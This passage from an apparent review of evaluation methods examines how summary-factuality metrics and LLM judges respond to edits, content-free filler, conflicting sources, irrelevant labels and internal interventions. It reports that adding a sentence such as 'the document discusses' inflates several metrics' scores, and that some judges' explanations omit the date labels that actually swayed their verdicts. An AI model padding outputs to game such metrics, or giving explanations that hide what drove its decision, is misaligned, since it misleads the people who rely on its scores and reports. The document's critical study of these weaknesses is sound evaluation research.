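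The next test was closer to a paired design. The edits that should matter were human corrections of inaccurate summaries, which changed as little text as possible. For the harmless edits, a GPT-4 model rewrote the summaries in eight ways, including paraphrasing, simplifying, replacing words with synonyms and reordering sentences. A good metric should score the corrected summaries higher than the originals and the rewritten ones about the same.

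ChatGPT-DA came closest to this. QuestEval's scores did not meaningfully improve after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite added negations that preserved the meaning, for example when an author who "mistakenly believed" something became one who "did not realize" that it was untrue. For most of the metrics, adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised the score at least as much as correcting the error did.

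The last of these edits, adding a true sentence, is not clearly harmless. It increases the share of the summary that the source supports, so a metric that averages over sentences should give a higher score. The higher score is a fault only if the metric should reflect whether the summary contains any error. Also, the corrections changed a few words while many of the rewrites changed most of the text, and some of the apparent oversensitivity to rewriting may come from that difference.

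### Sentences with no content

Ramprasad and Wallace then tried to raise the scores without improving the summaries, by adding text that contained no facts the source could support. They looked for word pairs that were especially common in high-scoring summaries and found phrases such as "the document discusses". In one version they added this phrase to every summary, and in another they added a sentence stating that the summary agreed with the document.

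Adding a sentence with no information to a summary raised the scores of SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck by about 0.10 to 0.15, similar to the gain from correcting a factual error. The gain was often larger than the difference in scores between summaries by strong models such as GPT-4 and those by much smaller ones. A developer could therefore move up a ranking by adding such a sentence to every summary. ChatGPT-DA's scores hardly changed.

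Ramprasad and Wallace picked four examples to illustrate the effect, and these also help explain it. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the score the metric would produce if it simply averaged the two parts.

| Metric | Summary alone | Added text alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
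| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

Averaging accounts for the whole increase in the MiniCheck and UniEval examples. These metrics gave a nearly perfect score to a sentence that makes no factual claim, which raised the average. Excluding such sentences before averaging should prevent this. In the other two examples, the increase was larger than averaging explains, so the added sentence may also have changed how the metric scored the original one.

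One could object that such texts are out of distribution. Ramprasad and Wallace reply that developers present these metrics as suitable for any document and summary. This reply is persuasive for a public ranking, where people have a reason to submit unusual texts, but less so for a metric that a company uses only on its own summarizer's output.

### When the source contradicts what the judge knows

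ChatGPT-DA did best in these tests, but a language model may grade a statement against what it learned in training instead of against the source. To test this, Ramprasad and Wallace used ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false versions and with articles altered to support the false versions.

Suppose an article is altered to place the Eiffel Tower in Lyon. A factuality metric that follows the source should score a summary that places the tower in Lyon above one that places it in Paris, which is true but unsupported by the article. GPT-4o-mini scored the unsupported summary higher in 3.1% of cases when the article contradicted established facts, compared with 0.2% when the article was correct. The average gap between the scores of supported and unsupported summaries was also smaller when the article contradicted the facts.

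The increase is large in relative terms, but the model still avoided this error in about 97% of cases. Ramprasad and Wallace say that GPT models "often" fall back on their own knowledge, which is a stronger claim than this figure supports. Altered articles may also keep details that fit the original fact, which would make the supported summary look less certain.

Later work found much larger effects in question answering. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced the correct answers in a judge's answer key with wrong ones and told the judge to grade by the key. On science questions with randomly chosen wrong answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, and it lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets.

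As a control, Lee and colleagues also replaced the key with a wrong answer that the judge already treated as correct, and accuracy hardly changed. The judges could therefore follow an incorrect key, and their failures came from the conflict between the key and their own knowledge. Telling GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key reduced its loss on the science questions from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason first increased the loss to 66.2.

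They conclude that greater capacity does not solve the problem. This fits their comparisons of open-weight models of different sizes, but GPT-5's results suggest that newer models can largely avoid it. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may make it worse, partly because GPT-5.2 lost the most accuracy on tasks that required its own knowledge when the prompt contained conflicting text. That result is weak evidence about judges, because GPT-5.2 followed the text when it should have used its memory, and the concern with judges is that they do the reverse.

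Neither study tested summaries. A developer can check a summary judge by altering one well-known fact in a source, then scoring one summary that matches the altered source and one that matches the truth. Scoring the same two summaries against the original source provides the baseline.

### Synonyms, paraphrases and negations in long documents

Mujahid and colleagues extended the tests of harmless edits to long documents. They used 351 summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights, 260 summaries of science fiction stories, and 100 answers that draw on several computer science papers. GPT-4o edited each text in seven ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying it, shortening it, replacing words with synonyms, reducing the variety of its vocabulary, adding negations that were supposed to preserve the meaning, and inserting an unrelated sentence from the source.

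The six metrics were AlignScore, UniEval, a larger version of MiniCheck, SummaC-Conv, its simpler relative SummaC-ZS, and BARTScore, which estimates how likely a language model would be to write the summary given the source. The table shows how three of the edits changed the average score. Each cell gives the figures for legal, fiction and scientific texts, in that order.

| Metric | Synonyms | Paraphrase | Negation |
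|---|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | −0.09, −0.01, −0.01 | −0.07, 0.00, −0.01 | −0.09, −0.01, −0.01 |
| MiniCheck | −0.01, −0.01, 0.00 | +0.01, 0.00, 0.00 | −0.44, −0.26, −0.13 |
| SummaC-Conv | −0.02, −0.01, 0.00 | −0.12, −0.01, 0.00 | −0.10, −0.01, −0.01 |
| SummaC-ZS | +0.01, +0.01, +0.01 | +0.01, −0.01, 0.00 | −0.16, −0.02, −0.05 |
| AlignScore | −0.04, +0.02, +0.01 | −0.14, −0.02, −0.01 | −0.14, +0.02, −0.01 |
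| UniEval | +0.01, +0.03, 0.00 | +0.04, +0.04, 0.00 | −0.43, −0.36, −0.41 |

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect on the average scores, except for BARTScore on legal texts, which fell by more than half, from 0.16 to 0.07. Paraphrasing had a larger effect on AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, but again mainly on legal texts. Rises and falls can cancel out in these averages, so the scores of individual summaries may have changed much more.

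A small change in score is also less reassuring when the original score is very low. BARTScore gave the unedited fiction summaries an average of 0.03, which left almost no room for a drop. The amount of source text a metric receives can affect its score more than a synonym does. AlignScore's average for the same unedited legal summaries rose from 0.36 to 0.64 when Mujahid and colleagues added two neighboring sentences on each side of every retrieved source sentence.

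How to interpret the negation results depends on whether synonym replacement and paraphrasing preserved the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues checked this with a natural language inference model, which compared each sentence of an edited summary with the original summary and flagged contradictions. It flagged 1.3% to 3.4% of sentences after synonym replacement, 0.4% to 2.3% after paraphrasing, and 54% to 68% after negation.

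Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high rate is expected, because the model checks one sentence at a time and may miss that the summary's overall meaning is unchanged. But their published example contains plain reversals. The edit changes neural solvers that "learn from observations of fluid dynamics" into solvers that "do not learn" from them, and a problem that "remains unsolved" into one that "remains solved".

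If many of the other negated summaries contain such errors, the large drops in UniEval and MiniCheck scores would be correct. Mujahid and colleagues treat these drops as a failure to handle logically equivalent negations, but the two metrics would then be the best of the six, since they hardly responded to synonyms but responded strongly to false statements. AlignScore's stable scores for negated fiction and scientific texts would be a defect.

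The data do not show which interpretation is right, because an inference model may flag a sentence simply for containing "not". No one checked all the edited summaries by hand, and the automatic check tested only for contradictions, so it could have missed a lost or added detail. Comparing a few dozen negated summaries with their originals by hand would settle the question.

### Edits aimed at one quality

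An edit can harm one quality of a summary without affecting another. For example, misspelling a word should lower a grammar score but not a score for agreement with the source. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) used this difference to test whether LLM judges distinguish between qualities in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*.

They collected definitions from about 300 papers and arranged 11 qualities in a tree, with overall quality at the top. They then designed 18 kinds of edit, each of which should lower one quality and any broader quality that includes it. GPT-4 applied the edits to 1,000 texts, including summaries of news and dialogues. The judges scored each text for one quality at a time. The table shows how much some of the edits lowered GPT-3.5's average scores on a five-point scale.

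| Edit | Grammaticality | Coherence | No contradictions | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Conflicting facts | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Unsupported details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 | 0.23 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.11 |

The judge often lowered scores that an edit should not have affected. Replacing facts with conflicting ones lowered the grammaticality score by 2.78 points, although "Apple is the best brand" is as grammatical as the statement it replaced. The judge also failed to lower some scores that should have fallen. Deleting a sentence barely changed the informativeness score, which is consistent with the evidence that LLM judges tend to miss omissions.

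Some of the other drops are legitimate because the qualities overlap. Informativeness measures how much of the required information a summary contains, and replacing a correct fact with a false one removes some of that information. Hu and colleagues' tree puts informativeness and contradiction on separate branches, but their human annotators agreed that conflicting facts should lower both scores. Spelling mistakes can also reduce informativeness if they make words unrecognizable. In the published example, however, "wantts" and "kno" are easy to understand, so the 1.22-point drop for contradictions is hard to justify.

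A tester can have people score the original and edited texts for each quality to learn whether the qualities really overlap or the judge is confusing them. If people also take half a point off informativeness after spelling mistakes are added, a judge that does the same is not confused. Hu and colleagues hired 40 annotators to decide which qualities each edit affected, and with the most detailed definitions, 94.4% of the decisions matched the researchers' expectations. But these decisions don't show how much a quality's score should change.

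Correlations between scores are harder to interpret. On an existing set of graded news summaries, GPT-3.5's fluency and coherence scores correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.38 for human experts. This is consistent with GPT-3.5 failing to distinguish the two qualities, but random error in human scores also lowers their correlations, and good writers may do well on both qualities. Sunkavalli therefore compares the overlap in LLM essay scores with the overlap in scores from trained human raters who worked under a matching design.

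In psychology, the halo effect is the tendency to let one impression influence every rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) describes its counterpart in LLM judges as a problem of discriminant validity, which requires measures of different things to give different results. A common precaution is to ask the judge about one criterion at a time, as *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) does in its main tests. Hu and colleagues already did this with their judges, so the precaution is not enough on its own.

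GPT-4 was more reliable than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should have dropped, but it also lowered more of the scores that should have stayed the same. The grading model Prometheus did worst on both counts. Telling the models to consider only the given criterion improved their grading slightly and inconsistently. When Hu and colleagues removed the criterion from the prompt, the models still penalized grammatical errors and contradictions, which suggests that they do so by default.

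These models are now old, but newer work also suggests that judges follow criteria loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criterion while keeping the health-related conversations and answers the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for answers by a Gemma model and 32.2% for answers by a Llama model. However, even a correct judge may not reverse every verdict, because an answer that never mentions surgery fails both "recommends surgery" and "recommends against surgery".

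### Two test suites from 2026

Several software packages now generate such edits automatically. *Judge Reliability Harness*, from the research organization RAND, includes both kinds. For the edit that should matter, a model rewrites a response so that it deserves the opposite verdict. The harmless edits change the layout, paraphrase the text, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. The package also submits identical copies to measure random variation.

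The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on two sets of responses to harmful requests, FORTRESS and HarmBench, and on student essays from the PERSUADE collection. The table shows how often the verdict or score matched the expected one, averaged over the four judges.

| Text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 83.3% | 68.2% | 37.5% |
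| Three layout changes | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 57.5% | 71.7% | 60.0% |
| Rewritten to reverse the verdict | 50.0% | 63.3% | Not tested |

The paper concludes that layout changes do more damage than changes in wording, but comparing each edit with the unedited copies does not consistently support this. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing lowered the match rate by about 26 points, while the layout changes lowered it by at most 11. On the essays, the judges matched the expected score more often after paraphrasing than on the unedited copies.

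This odd result is possible because the package compares each score with an expected label, not with the judge's own score for the original. A judge that gives an essay a 3 both before and after a layout change is stable, but it fails the test if the label is 4. The figures therefore combine instability with ordinary disagreement with the label. Most of the tests also used only about ten texts per judge, and a rate of 50% on ten texts is compatible with a true rate from 19% to 81%.

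The suite's tests of AI agents show the value of editing in both directions. The researchers started from records of agents responding to harmful requests and made 16 versions that should fail the grading criteria and 16 that should pass. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both graded 81.3% of these correctly, but Claude was more accurate on the passing versions (93.8%, against 68.8% of the failing ones) and Gemini on the failing versions (87.5%, against 75.0% of the passing ones). The difference is uncertain with so few records, but overall accuracy alone would not have shown it.

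*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges without human labels. It damages a good response and asks the judge which version is better, so the judge should always choose the original. The five edits are cutting the ending, shuffling sentences, changing numbers, removing names, and repeating sentences to add useless length. The judge sees each pair in both orders. KC tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on ten responses in each of four languages.

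| Language | Chose the undamaged response | Same choice in both orders | Combined reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63.0% | 0.700 |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67.0% | 0.714 |
| Arabic | 77.0% | 64.0% | 0.695 |
| Swahili | 66.0% | 48.0% | 0.550 |

The combined score rises with accuracy and consistency and falls with penalties for favoring the first position or longer responses. Its average over the four languages is 0.665, as in the paper's table, although the text gives 0.614. The paper reports a gap of 23 points between Hindi and Swahili, but the gap is 16 points, which is 23% of the Hindi score.

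The edits may do more damage in some languages than in others. The edit that removes names relies partly on capital letters, which the Hindi and Arabic scripts do not have, and the edit that changes numbers has no effect on a response that contains none. When an edit leaves the text almost intact, choosing the edited version is hardly a mistake.

BabelJudge does not include harmless edits to the text. Swapping the order of the two versions tests one kind of stability, but a judge that always preferred the original wording would still score well. Adding pairs in which one version differs only by approved synonyms would expose such a judge. The correct verdict for these pairs would be a tie, which BabelJudge already allows.

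## Checking the explanation inside the model

An edit test can show that a score depends on a passage, but not how the scorer gets from the passage to the score. If an LLM judge lowers the bridge summary's score when "feared" replaces "found", it may have compared the sentence with the newspaper article and detected a contradiction. It may instead have learned that summaries with words like "feared" tend to get low grades, or it may lower the score for any unusual phrase. The score change could be the same in all three cases, even though the judge uses the article only in the first.

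Further edits can distinguish between some of these explanations. Researchers who have a copy of the model can also change its internal calculations and measure the effect on the score.

### Following one error through two judges

*Beyond Scores* (Vasava and Jiang, 2026) traced small errors through two judges that grade news summaries. GPT-4o inserted one error at a time into summaries from CNN/DailyMail, a collection of news articles. The table shows the paper's eight kinds of error applied to the bridge summary.

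| Quality affected | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Wrong preposition | "close the Mill Street bridge at March" |
| Readability | Wrong tense | "Repairs should took six weeks" |
| Readability | Spelling mistake | "Inspecters found rust" |
| Readability | Changed order | "Found rust inspectors" |
| Adequacy | Swapped name | "King Street bridge" |
| Adequacy | Changed number or date | "nine weeks" |
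| Adequacy | Wrong reference | "two of their steel supports" |
| Adequacy | Antonym or negation | "The council will open" |

GPT-4o also listed the words it had replaced, so the researchers knew where each error was. They checked about 20 pairs of each kind by hand, and usually 19 or 20 were correct.

The judges were Themis, fine-tuned from Llama 3 8B, and a Prometheus model fine-tuned from Mistral 7B. Both have 32 layers, numbered here from 0 to 31. Each layer combines attention with an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Each judge calculates its rating from the activations, or internal numbers, at the last position in the prompt.

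Activation patching shows which parts of a model carry the effect of an error. The researchers run the model on the original summary and save its activations. They then run it on the edited summary, replace the activations at one layer and position with the saved ones, and let the model finish. The effect of the patch is

effect = (X_patched − X_corrupt) / (X_clean − X_corrupt)

where X is an output such as the expected rating, "clean" refers to the original summary and "corrupt" to the edited one. If the expected rating is 4.0 for the original, 3.0 for the edited version and 3.6 after the patch, the effect is 0.6. The patch has undone 60% of the drop.

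The logit lens shows how far the rating has formed at each layer. For example, it takes the activations at the last position after layer 10, skips the remaining layers, and applies the model's final output step. This gives a probability for each rating from 1 to 5. The method is approximate because earlier layers may hold information in a form that the final step cannot decode.

Attention-head knockout tests smaller parts of the model. Each layer has 32 attention heads that work in parallel. The researchers set one head's output to zero while the model grades the edited summary, and repeat this for all 1,024 heads. If the rating moves back toward the original rating, that head contributed to the change.

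### Where the rating forms

In layers 0 to 5, patching the MLPs had the most effect at the changed word. For wrong prepositions, the effect of patching attention extended to the next two or three tokens, as one would expect from a grammar check. For swapped names and numbers, the effect stayed on the changed word and appeared in the middle layers, which Vasava and Jiang interpret as retrieval from the article.

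At the last position in Themis, attention had the most effect in layers 13 to 15, and the MLPs mattered more after that. Patching one layer's MLP had an average effect of 0.010 below layer 15 and 0.151 from layer 15 upward. Under the logit lens, the five ratings had almost no probability until about layer 22, then appeared suddenly around layer 26, or layer 25 in Prometheus. Both figures were the same on XSum, a set of one-sentence summaries of BBC articles.

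Vasava and Jiang conclude that the judges work in two stages. Attention below layer 15 compares the text and routes the result to the last position, and the MLPs above that layer turn the result into a rating.

The knockout results support this better for Themis than for Prometheus. In Themis, 30% of the heads with a clear effect were in layers 10 and 11, almost five times the share expected if they were spread evenly across layers. In Prometheus, 40% were in layers 10 to 15, only about twice the share expected from an even spread.

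Themis's rating settled at 2 for summaries with swapped names or antonyms, 4 for those with tense errors and 3 for the rest. Prometheus gave a 1 for swapped names and antonyms and a 4 for most other errors. This order makes sense because a wrong name misleads readers more than a wrong tense does. But these are ratings of the edited summaries, not score changes, so differences between the original summaries could contribute to the gaps.

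The researchers also repeated the tests on Llama 3 8B without the fine-tuning that produced Themis.

| Measure | Llama 3 8B | Themis |
|---|---|---|
| Average MLP effect below layer 15 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| Average MLP effect from layer 15 upward | 0.131 | 0.151 |
| Layer at which the rating forms | 28 | 26 |

The base model already moved information to the last position in the same layers. Fine-tuning made the two stages more distinct and caused the rating to form two layers earlier. The paper's own comparison gives 0.125 for Themis in the second row, but that figure is for swapped names alone.

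It is less clear that fine-tuning made the model detect more errors. Vasava and Jiang write that the base model's rating changed for about 39% of pairs and that the share was much higher for Themis. But their pooled results contain 1,927 pairs for the base model and only 1,361 for Themis. If both models started with the same number of pairs, Themis's rating changed for fewer of them, unless other filters account for the difference.

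### Orderly processing and shortcuts

The paper describes the judges' process as structured evaluation "rather than an ad-hoc rating-generation shortcut". There is good evidence that the process is structured, but a shortcut could have the same structure.

One reason for doubt is that the main analysis includes only pairs whose expected rating changed by at least 0.05 points. The researchers needed a filter because the patching formula divides by the score change. But only 25% to 40% of the pairs with readability errors and 50% to 70% of those with adequacy errors passed it. The judges' ratings therefore hardly changed for 30% to 50% of the adequacy errors, most of which made the summary false. The study leaves out these cases, which are the most likely to expose a judge that does not really check the article.

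Some of the structure that patching finds would appear however the judge reached its rating. The two versions of a summary differ in one place, and the model produces its rating at another. Only attention moves information between positions, so any error that changes the rating must do so through attention. Patching shows which layers move this information, but not whether it represents a contradiction of the article or an unusual word.

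The base model raises a similar problem. It had no special training as a judge, yet it had the same routing and its rating also formed late. Llama 3 may produce any one-token answer this way. Asking Themis to rate something unrelated to quality, such as the article's length, would show whether the two stages are specific to evaluation.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) added irrelevant cues to the answers a judge model was grading, such as "GPT-4:" before an answer or a note that 92% of reviewers had found it helpful. In three open models, the cues that changed scores shifted the models' activations in consistent directions, which became more distinct in later layers. Adding such a shift while the model graded an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from a biased case restored the original one. Random shifts of the same size had roughly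 a tenth of the effect. Xu and colleagues claim only that these shifts are enough to control the score, not that they are how the judge normally arrives at it.

Two controls would test the claim about evaluation more directly. The researchers could trace the effect of faithful synonyms that change the rating. If these affect the rating through the same path as factual errors, the path is not specific to errors. The researchers could also change the article so that "nine weeks" is correct. A judge that compares the summary with the article should then rate the edited summary higher than the original.

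The study also has little bearing on omissions, because all of its edits change or move a few words, and a summary with a missing sentence has no changed word at which to patch. Vasava and Jiang did not test summaries with several errors, which may interact.

### Changes that arise in the output stage

Vasava and Jiang believe theirs is the first systematic study of the mechanisms inside models that judge generated text. A few months earlier, in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) had traced judgments in five open models to learn why a model's judgment can depend on the answer format, though they didn't study summary grading. For example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

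The researchers found a set of components in the middle and later layers that the models used for both ratings and yes-or-no answers. The models used other components, mostly near the end, for only one of these formats. Switching off the shared components destroyed the models' ability to judge. In four of the five models, this generally harmed answers to factual questions less than switching off the same number of random components did.

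Feldhus and colleagues then copied the activations of the shared components from a prompt that led to a top rating into a yes-or-no prompt that would normally lead to "No". In Qwen2.5 7B, this changed at least 99% of the answers on three of the tasks with the most pairs. In Gemma 3 27B, it changed 97% of the answers on one task and about 5% or fewer on the other four. They attribute the failures to the output stage but acknowledge that the shared components may themselves depend on the format in those cases.

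If the two-part account is right, an edit can change a score by changing the model's judgment or by changing how the output stage converts that judgment into a number. A tester can check for the second without access to the model's activations by repeating the test in another format, such as asking the model whether the summary is good. If deleting a sentence lowers the rating but leaves the probability of "yes" unchanged, the output stage is a likely cause.

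### An edit result traced to its cause

In an earlier study, He et al. traced the result of an edit test to a specific design choice in MAUVE, which compares a collection of generated texts with a collection of human-written ones. MAUVE does not score individual summaries, but the method they used to find the cause would also work for summary scorers.

MAUVE uses a language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called features, taken from the text's final token. The researchers suspected that these features might mostly reflect the end of the text. To test this, they took 1,000 Wikipedia paragraphs of about 256 tokens and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each with random ones, varying where the replacement occurred.

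| Location of the random tokens | Change in MAUVE with GPT-2 features | Change with RoBERTa features |
|---|---|---|
| Start | −1.3% | −96.1% |
| Middle | −6.5% | −89.7% |
| End | −99.4% | −96.3% |

With features from GPT-2, the default model, replacing ten tokens at the start of every text with random ones hardly changed the score, but doing the same at the end reduced it almost to zero. Using RoBERTa features removed most of this difference, and ELECTRA features gave similar results to RoBERTa's. When the researchers shuffled ten tokens instead of replacing them, the score with GPT-2 features again dropped sharply only when the shuffled tokens were at the end.

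He and colleagues predicted the weakness from the design and then largely removed it by changing one component, which is stronger evidence about the cause than the edits alone. They are less certain why GPT-2 behaves this way. They found that its attention goes mostly to nearby tokens, while RoBERTa's often goes to particular tokens anywhere in the text. But the two models also differ in their training, so replacing one with the other does not isolate the effect of attention. Keeping GPT-2 and averaging the features of all the tokens would test the role of the final token more directly.

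### Whether attention weights explain an output

Attention weights are easy to display, so it can be tempting to use them instead of editing the text. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether the words with the highest weights matter most to the output. They used recurrent networks, an older type of model that reads a text word by word, on tasks such as classifying film reviews.

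Jain and Wallace first deleted each word in turn and compared the resulting changes in output with the attention weights. The average rank correlation was between 0.05 and 0.44, depending on the dataset and the predicted class. They then kept the rest of the model fixed and searched for different attention weights that gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", but the prediction was the same. They argue that highlighting "waste" as the reason for the prediction is therefore misleading.

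Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but object to the second argument. A trained model calculates its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace chose new weights separately for each text, so they did not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can be one explanation of an output without being the only one.

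They proposed several tests of whether attention weights are informative. One gives every word equal weight, which hardly reduced performance on three of six datasets, so attention could not explain much there. Another test transfers the weights to a simpler model that sees each word without its context. The simpler model's F1 score for identifying diabetes patients from hospital records was 0.75 with the original weights, 0.50 with weights from a model trained to make the same predictions using different attention, and 0.40 with equal weights. The original weights therefore contained useful information about which words mattered, although the alternative weights worked just as well on one of the four datasets in this test.

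Both sides accept that attention weights were a poor guide to the effect of deleting a word, and this is the most relevant result for someone testing a summary scorer. The exact correlations do not carry over to a judge like Themis, which has 1,024 attention heads, because the networks tested had a single attention layer. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that attention can still help with diagnosis, and it led one of the iTELL engineers to the global-attention setting.

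### Asking the judge for its reasons

An LLM judge can also explain its own verdict. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether verdicts and explanations stay the same when only the labels on two summaries change. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters judged 1,000 pairs. In most tests, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases of each other, written by the same language model. Two people each reviewed 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties.

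The judges saw the pairs under five conditions: without labels, with labels saying that a language model wrote summary 1 and a traditional program wrote summary 2, with those labels reversed, with uninformative placebo labels, and with reversed labels that the researchers then corrected. The table shows how often the judges chose summary 1 when the prompt asked for a verdict and a brief explanation. They never declared a tie with this prompt.

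| Judge | No labels | Original labels | Reversed labels | Placebo labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Labels clearly affected the verdicts, but for the most part their presence seems to have mattered more than their content. If the judges had simply favored the summary labeled as a language model's work, reversing the labels would have moved most of their choices to summary 2. Instead, three judges chose summary 1 equally often under both labelings, and only Gemma and Llama shifted partway toward summary 2.

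When the researchers corrected the labels after each judge's first answer, the five judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Mistral changed 76%, even though it chose summary 1 every time under both the original and the reversed labels. It may have been reacting to the correction itself.

The evidence about the explanations is harder to use. Tapwal and colleagues report that explanations changed greatly even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their formula, distances that large require the two explanations to have strongly negative similarity, which is implausible when both explain the same comparison. They also measured whether explanations echo the label, scoring each one 1 if its wording is closer to the favored label and 0 if it is closer to the other. The averages were about 0.43 for Mistral, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama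 and at most 0.10 for the rest. Because all are below 0.5, the explanations did not usually lean toward the favored label.

A different prompt made the verdicts much more stable by requiring the judge to write notes with supporting quotations before scoring and to base its verdict only on those notes. The judges then declared ties in 82% to 94% of the unlabeled pairs and almost as many of the labeled ones, and only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the labels were corrected. A tie is usually right for pairs this similar, but the prompt also needs testing on pairs in which one summary is clearly better. The study reports no confidence intervals.

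*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) provides clearer evidence that explanations can leave out what changed a verdict. Six judges compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. The researchers labeled one text in each pair as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date, and none of its explanations mentioned dates. Claude 3 Haiku chose the first story 71 points more often when it had the newer date, and its explanations never mentioned dates either.

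Some judges did mention the dates. On factual questions, 46% of Gemma 3 27B's explanations and 57% of Qwen3 235B's referred to them, but the dates still shifted the two models' choices by 37 and 32 points. On stories, the judges almost never mentioned the dates, even though their choices still shifted. These models are no longer the strongest available, and Marioriyad and colleagues did not test summaries. Still, a tester who read only GPT-4o's explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the date mattered.

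This agrees with the evidence from classroom transcripts, where the sentences LLMs named as influential rarely matched the Shapley rankings of the fine-tuned scorers. Stated reasons are more useful as suggestions for what to edit. If a judge's explanation for a low score is that the bridge summary gives no reopening date, the tester can score one version with the correct date added and a control version with another sentence of similar length added. If the date raises the score no more than the control sentence does, the missing date probably did not cause the low score.
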